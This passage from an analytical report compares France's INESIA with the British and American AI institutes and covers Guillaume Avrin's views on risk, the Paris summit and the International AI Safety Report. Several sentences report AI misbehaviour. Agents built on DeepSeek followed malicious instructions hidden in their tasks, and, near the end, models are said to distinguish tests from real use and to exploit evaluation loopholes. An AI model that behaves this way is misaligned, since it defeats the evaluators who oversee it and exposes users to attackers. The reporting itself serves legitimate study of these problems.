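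ANSSI's initiative was smaller. In August, La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (2026) reported that the agency was receiving many requests to assess products that contain AI. It had issued a tender, addressed to a working group called Sepia, for a second opinion on how it planned to conduct future evaluations. Nothing indicates that INESIA ordered the review, and ANSSI has its own reasons to want one, since it already evaluates the security of conventional products.

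Asking outsiders to criticise a method before using it is good practice, but ANSSI could also have asked LNE, the national metrology laboratory, which specialises in designing tests and is a fellow member of INESIA. ANSSI may have wanted a reviewer with no stake in the answer, or expertise in attacks that LNE lacks. A less flattering possibility is that INESIA's members still work mostly on their own.

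### The British and American institutes

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American institute began at the same time and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Both first focused on advanced models and the companies that build them, whereas INESIA started with a group of public laboratories and a European law.

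| | INESIA | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Federation of four bodies under two departments | Directorate of the science and technology ministry | Centre within NIST, part of the Commerce Department |
| Staff and budget | Members' own staff, with support from France 2030 | Over 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year (2025) | $10 million from Congress for 2024 |
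| Access before release | No agreement with a developer at its launch | Tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models since 2024 | Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since August 2024 |
| Published results | First batch in December 2026 | Test reports, free testing software and a report on trends | Test reports, including one on the Chinese developer DeepSeek |
| Remit | All systems under the EU AI Act, plus the security of advanced models | Serious risks from advanced AI, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime | Voluntary standards, national security risks and foreign models |

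The first row shows that neither the British nor the American institute has legal personality, since each is a unit of a larger government body. INESIA's lack of it therefore cannot explain much of the difference between INESIA and the other two. They differ from INESIA in that each has a single parent body, a director and staff who work for it full time.

This matters most for access to unreleased models, because a company that hands one over wants to know who will be responsible if it leaks. In Britain and the United States, the company can make an agreement with one ministry or agency. With INESIA, it would have to deal with one of the members or with a steering department, and then settle which of the other bodies may see the model. In late 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release,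 so they could compare findings and warn the developers while the models could still be changed.

INESIA can do useful work without such access, as the American centre showed in 2025 when it tested DeepSeek models that anyone could download. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. INESIA's members could study any published model in the same way, including those of Mistral, the leading French developer. Results that embarrassed Mistral would be a good test of the institute's independence, particularly because the DGE's job is to help French companies.

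Funding is harder to compare. Inria's whole programme is worth less than a fifth of what the British institute receives in a year, but this excludes what ANSSI, LNE and PEReN spend on AI from their own budgets. The British money pays for a large team in one place with a single set of priorities, which the French money does not.

### For and against a federation

The best argument for the French design is that it was quick to set up. The government needed no law or recruitment campaign, and it had an institute to present when foreign leaders arrived in Paris less than two weeks later. A new agency would also have had to compete with ANSSI, Inria and LNE for a small pool of specialists, which might have weakened the bodies already doing the work. It could not have matched LNE's long experience of testing AI within a year or two.

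INESIA's federated structure also suits its remit, which covers medical software, robots, chatbots and cyberattacks. This work requires several kinds of expertise, and a federation can call on each when a project needs it.

INESIA was launched quickly but was slow to publish. Britain announced a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023, turned it into an institute that November and published its first test results and testing software in May 2024, about 13 months after the announcement. INESIA took 22 months from its launch to publish its first batch of work, even though its members had already been cooperating for more than a year. Its federated structure only partly explains the delay. France 2030 also took years to release money for other AI projects, so a new agency funded the same way would have had to wait too.

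The lack of a leader is a more basic weakness. Each member has a main job, and its director will be judged on that job. When ANSSI has to respond to a wave of cyberattacks, or LNE has paying clients waiting, INESIA's projects are the easiest to postpone. Nobody has both the duty to deliver those projects and the power to insist that members prioritize them.

Viginum, the SGDSN service that detects foreign digital interference, follows a different model from INESIA. The government created it by decree in 2021, attached it directly to the SGDSN and gave it a defined task and an ethics and scientific committee. During the municipal elections of early 2026, it helped the SGDSN detect at least four large foreign operations, and the secretariat published regular bulletins. At the time of the March hearing, INESIA had a roadmap, while Roche could already tell deputies what Viginum had found and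 how a February decree had widened the data it could collect.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to INESIA, because Viginum has a narrower task and started more than three years earlier. Still, it suggests a fairly cheap remedy. The government could leave the specialists where they are and add a director with a small permanent team, a published budget and the authority to commission work from the four members. That would keep most of the advantages of a federation and give developers, foreign institutes and parliament a person to contact.

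## Avrin's public views on AI risk, the Paris summit and the International AI Safety Report

On 28 May 2024, eight months before INESIA launched, Avrin spoke about AI risk at a Paris city hall hearing on AI and information. He appeared alongside Asma Mhalla, a political scientist who studies technology and power. The city's transcript, *L'IA et l'information* (Ville de Paris, 2024), has several obvious errors but records his views at length, including his opinion of existential risk (the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future).

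### Avrin at Paris city hall

Avrin's main reason for dealing with risk was economic. He said that AI would not spread without trust, so France needed protocols and test environments to find out what could go wrong. Unreliable systems would also face practical obstacles. For example, no driverless car would reach French roads until an insurer agreed to cover it, and judges and lawyers had no training in disputes over AI.

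Mhalla had warned that armies under time pressure would give up permanent human control and rely on the machine. Avrin replied with the example of AI systems that read medical scans. Under EU rules, he said, assessors judge these systems as though no radiologist would check their answers, even if the designers require a radiologist's approval. He found this reassuring because he expected people to question AI less as it improved.

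He treated disinformation as a harm already occurring worldwide. To counter it, he proposed watermarks, tools to help the public recognise AI-generated content, and better evaluation of the most advanced models.

Avrin spent longer on technological dependence. He said that American image generators drew Victorian buildings when asked for a street scene, never the Haussmann architecture of Paris, and that companies adopting models built for English would put themselves at a disadvantage. American investors in Mistral were largely paying for computing power in the United States, so their money returned there. But he did not want France to cut itself off. Mistral's founders had learned to train large systems at American companies, and he encouraged the firm to work with American cloud providers. Discussing the trade deficit, he warned that without more competitive companies there might be no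 France in 50 years, or at least not one with the same standard of living.

Avrin urged the councillors to be wary of what he called the Anglo-Saxon analysis of existential risk. He said its promoters wanted to stop the spread of open-source models and keep the profits for themselves, so "exaggerating existential risks is a way of keeping control of the technology". He added that Europeans who wanted very strict rules for models in the EU AI Act thought they were resisting American influence but were using arguments imported from America.

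Avrin did not deny that generative AI was risky, but he said that chemical weapons were perhaps not its most immediate danger. He did not discuss loss of control, in which an AI system acts against people's wishes and they cannot stop it, so his view of that risk is not clear from the hearing.

Suspicion of the companies is reasonable, since a firm that sells access to a closed model gains when governments restrict free alternatives. But the danger could be real even if the companies benefit from warning about it. France also had its own interest, because Mistral had become known for models that anyone could download. The argument also applies poorly to academics such as Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report and whom Avrin was advising at the time.

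Later evidence has made weapons a more pressing concern than Avrin suggested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out, after testing, that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. It also describes growing evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks.

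### Measurement and red teaming

Avrin criticized Britain, which had held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. He thought the British initiative had a lot to do with politics and marketing, and pointed out that Europe had worked on evaluation for years and invested nearly €300 million in test facilities. He ranked the American standards institute NIST first in the world for AI evaluation, LNE probably second and Japan's National Institute of Informatics third. He was not a neutral judge, since he had been head of AI evaluation at LNE.

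Avrin said that the usual approach to AI evaluation is metrological and aims for reproducible results, while the British approach resembled a cybersecurity exercise, in which a tester might spend five days trying to make a model produce a computer virus. The British approach appears in the transcript as "rectiligne", French for "straight", which is almost certainly a mishearing of "red teaming". Avrin found this approach interesting because it helps establish a system's limits.

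Evaluators need both repeatable tests, which can show how often a model fails at a known task, and determined attackers, who may find a failure that nobody had thought to measure. If a model can write a dangerous virus, a single success may matter more than its average result.

Avrin also announced that the state would set up a centre of expertise on evaluating advanced AI, probably linked to a very large public supercomputer due in 2026. This was most likely an early version of the plan that became INESIA. If so, he described the project publicly eight months before its launch, but his remarks do not show whose idea it was.

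### The Paris summit

On 10 and 11 February 2025, France hosted the AI Action Summit, the third in the series that began at Bletchley Park. Its five themes were public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Safety came under trust, as it had in Avrin's remarks at city hall.

The projects the French government listed under that heading included a ranking of the security of AI systems, a tool to detect deepfakes in under three seconds, an OECD challenge on trust in AI, and a foundation to take the French research programme confiance.ai abroad. ANSSI also ran a crisis exercise with companies and AI developers. The exercise used two scenarios in which attackers compromised the AI supply chain, meaning the outside software, data and models a system depends on (ANSSI, 2025).

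Anne Bouverot, President Macron's special envoy, led the preparations, so the choice of themes was not Avrin's. His office's documented contribution is its partnership in the ranking of language models in French, which Inria announced around the summit. The ranking is a modest step toward a wish Avrin had expressed at city hall. He wanted France to hold a kind of AI Olympics over several years, open to the world's best teams, so that it could keep control of the metrics and prevent outsiders from imposing theirs.

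Critics thought the summit had lost its purpose. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published two pieces making this case. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* says the earlier summits were meant to build scientific agreement on the risks of the most advanced AI, have companies present their safety plans, and encourage cooperation on cross-border risks. France instead invited about 100 countries and added days of scientific and cultural events. Banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction". RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* argues that France sidelined the scientists behind the International AI Safety Report and left no place in the programme for companies to report on the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul.

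The more serious criticism is the lack of follow-up. A voluntary promise has little force unless someone asks in public whether the company has kept it, and the Paris summit was the obvious place to ask. Even so, Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated their frameworks during 2025.

The organisers had good reasons for a broader agenda. For many governments, jobs, access to computing power and the dominance of a few foreign companies were more immediate concerns than the most advanced models, and a meeting only about rare catastrophes would have given them little reason to attend. In much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, probably fewer than one person in ten uses AI. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister whose country hosted the next summit, makes a similar case in a foreword to the 2026 safety report, tying safety to inclusion and fair access to computing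 and data.

But the organisers could have broadened the agenda without dropping the companies' commitments. The programme lasted most of a week, and they could have set aside an hour of it for the commitments.

About 60 countries and organisations, including France, China, India and the European Union, signed the final *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. Its priorities are wider access to AI, trustworthy systems, competitive markets, good effects on work, environmental sustainability and international cooperation. The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there but added none. On risk, they promised further work on transparency and the integrity of information.

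The United States and Britain declined to sign the statement. Princeton University's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* recounts that Vice President J. D. Vance used his speech in Paris to signal that American policy was moving from safety to opportunity. The British government said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough to address national security. France could hardly have satisfied both, since stronger language on security risks might have won over Britain but would not have won over Vance. The British objection does support the critics, however.

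### The International AI Safety Report

The countries at Bletchley Park agreed to support a scientific report on advanced AI. Britain commissioned it and asked Bengio to chair it. Britain's AI Security Institute and Canada's Mila provide the secretariat, which handles administration, while independent experts write the report and have full discretion over its content. An interim edition appeared in May 2024 and the first full one in January 2025, with contributions from 96 experts.

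An Expert Advisory Panel advises Bengio on the report's content. Each of the 30 countries invited to Bletchley could nominate one member, as could the UN, the EU and the OECD. Members also promote the findings in their own countries, according to the UK government's notice, *International AI Safety Report*. Canada nominated its chief science adviser, China a professor and Japan a technology executive at Sony. France nominated Avrin, who was the official in charge of its AI strategy and a specialist in evaluation.

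The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) lists Avrin under the General Directorate of Enterprises (DGE). The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) lists him under the National Coordination for Artificial Intelligence, though he held the same post both times.

Avrin's place on the panel does not show that he wrote or agreed with any particular passage. The French edition, *Rapport international sur la sûreté de l'IA* (Bengio, 2025), carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of any individual contributor or supporting government. The experts also state that they still disagree on questions large and small. Procedures published by the UK government (2024) allow the report to note dissenting views when attempts at consensus fail. Readers therefore cannot use the report to infer views on loss of control that Avrin has not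 stated himself.

The British list of panel members still named Avrin on 4 July 2025, by which time he had probably left office. The 2026 edition, published in February while the coordinator's post was vacant, does not list him as an author. France's panel member was almost certainly Jonathan Collas, whose name is the only one left once the others are matched to their countries. Inria had a larger part in the writing through its researcher Carina Prunkl, one of the two lead writers, and Gaël Varoquaux, a senior adviser.

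The 2026 panel had members from 29 countries, not including the United States, and gave "technical feedback only". The writers also limited the report to risks from the most capable systems, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered. They did this after consultation, and partly to avoid duplicating the work of a new UN scientific panel. The report had begun alongside the AI summits, whose scope the Paris summit had broadened a year earlier.

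### The international network of institutes

Government institutes that test AI formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024, with France among the members. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator, the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

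The new name could almost describe Avrin's career. A 2022 biography for the OECD's *International Conference on AI in Work, Innovation, Productivity and Skills* described him as coordinating international groups that hoped to converge on a metrology of AI. Nothing indicates he influenced the change, which happened about six months after he left government. The word "safety" had also gone out of favour in Washington and London.

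In February 2026, the network published its first points of agreement and a set of open questions in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They concern automated evaluation, in which software gives a model many tasks and scores the answers. NIST (2026) called the result a "preliminary consensus" and said it reflected much of the American centre's own work, including draft guidance on benchmarks. It also promised that the centre would continue to advocate for American interests. The United States had refused to sign the Paris statement and was absent from the 2026 safety panel, but was still willing to agree on how to test models. This gives some support to Avrin's belief that measurement can be a basis for cooperation.

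In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science developed this work into guidance. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) begins with how to define an evaluation's objectives and select suitable tests. Avrin's 2021 argument for describing the test conditions rests on the same principle, that evaluators should decide what to measure before choosing a test, instead of running a convenient benchmark and deciding afterwards what it measured.

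In UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, written after a later meeting in Seoul, the network argues that trust and adoption depend on a shared understanding of why AI systems behave as they do. Avrin asked for less in 2021, when he was willing to trust a black box as far as its test results justified. His position was reasonable for the robots and image classifiers that LNE tested. It is weaker for current language models, because Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.
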